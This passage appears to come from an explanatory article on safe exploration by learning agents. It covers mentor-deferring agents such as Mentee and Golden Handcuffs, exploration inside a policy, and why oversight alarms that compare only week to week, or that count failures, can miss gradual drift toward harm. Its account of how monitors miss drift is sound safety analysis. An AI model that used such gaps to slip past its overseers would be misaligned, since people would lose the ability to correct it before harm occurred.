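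Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an alternative called Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor needn't be an expert, but people have to trust the mentor not to do whatever they are worried about.

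Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a similar mentor but also make the agent wary of new plans. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. If L = 1,000 and the agent sees a 0.1% chance of that reward from a new plan that would otherwise earn 1, the plan's expected value is just below zero, so the agent prefers a familiar plan worth 0.9. An override also gives the mentor control when the agent's predicted value drops below a threshold.

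### Exploration inside the policy

An agent can still experiment after developers switch off random exploration. The learning algorithm adds exploration across episodes, such as epsilon-greedy steps, to improve later policies. This often lowers reward in the current episode, and developers can control its amount. Exploration within an episode is part of the policy. For example, a delivery robot might brake hard at the start of each trip because it has learned that this shows how slippery the pavement is.

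Freezing the policy and removing the random noise stops the first kind of exploration but not the second. Limits on policy change don't prevent the second kind either, since a robot that brakes hard on every trip isn't changing its policy. A cost constraint can cover both if it counts every dangerous stop, whatever the reason for it. (For an agent that learns continuously without episodes, the boundary between the two kinds largely disappears.)

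Exploration within an episode also serves whatever goal the agent has learned, which may be wrong. If every customer in training had a green door, the robot may have learned to look for green doors. It would explore a new street efficiently to find one, but would have no reason to check whether the customer lived there.

### Does gradual change help overseers?

The usual argument for gradual change is that it gives people time to step in. In the kerb example, an alarm that goes off when the path is 20 cm from the original would leave 40 days to correct the robot. If the path moved 60 cm in one update, people might get no warning before the accident.

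The same drift is only 7 cm a week, so an alarm that compares each week with the last could miss it, and people who rely on their own impressions might too. Gradual change therefore gives overseers more time only if they compare the agent with a fixed reference.

Failure counts are a slow substitute for such a comparison. If drift raises a robot's failure rate from 1% to 2% of trips, overseers need about 800 trips at the higher rate to have a good chance of detecting the rise, or 40 days at 20 trips a day. When harm begins at a sharp boundary such as a kerb, the failure count may not change until the robot reaches the boundary. Overseers would have earlier warning from a measure that rises as the robot gets closer to the kerb.

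Overseers also need to recognise danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider letting a person block risky actions. They agree that this is better than Mentee, their agent which explores by deferring to a mentor, if the person can identify which actions are risky. But they argue that in complex environments, a mentor may never take some dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent begins it. More time to watch then helps little, and the agent would be safer leaving exploration to the mentor.
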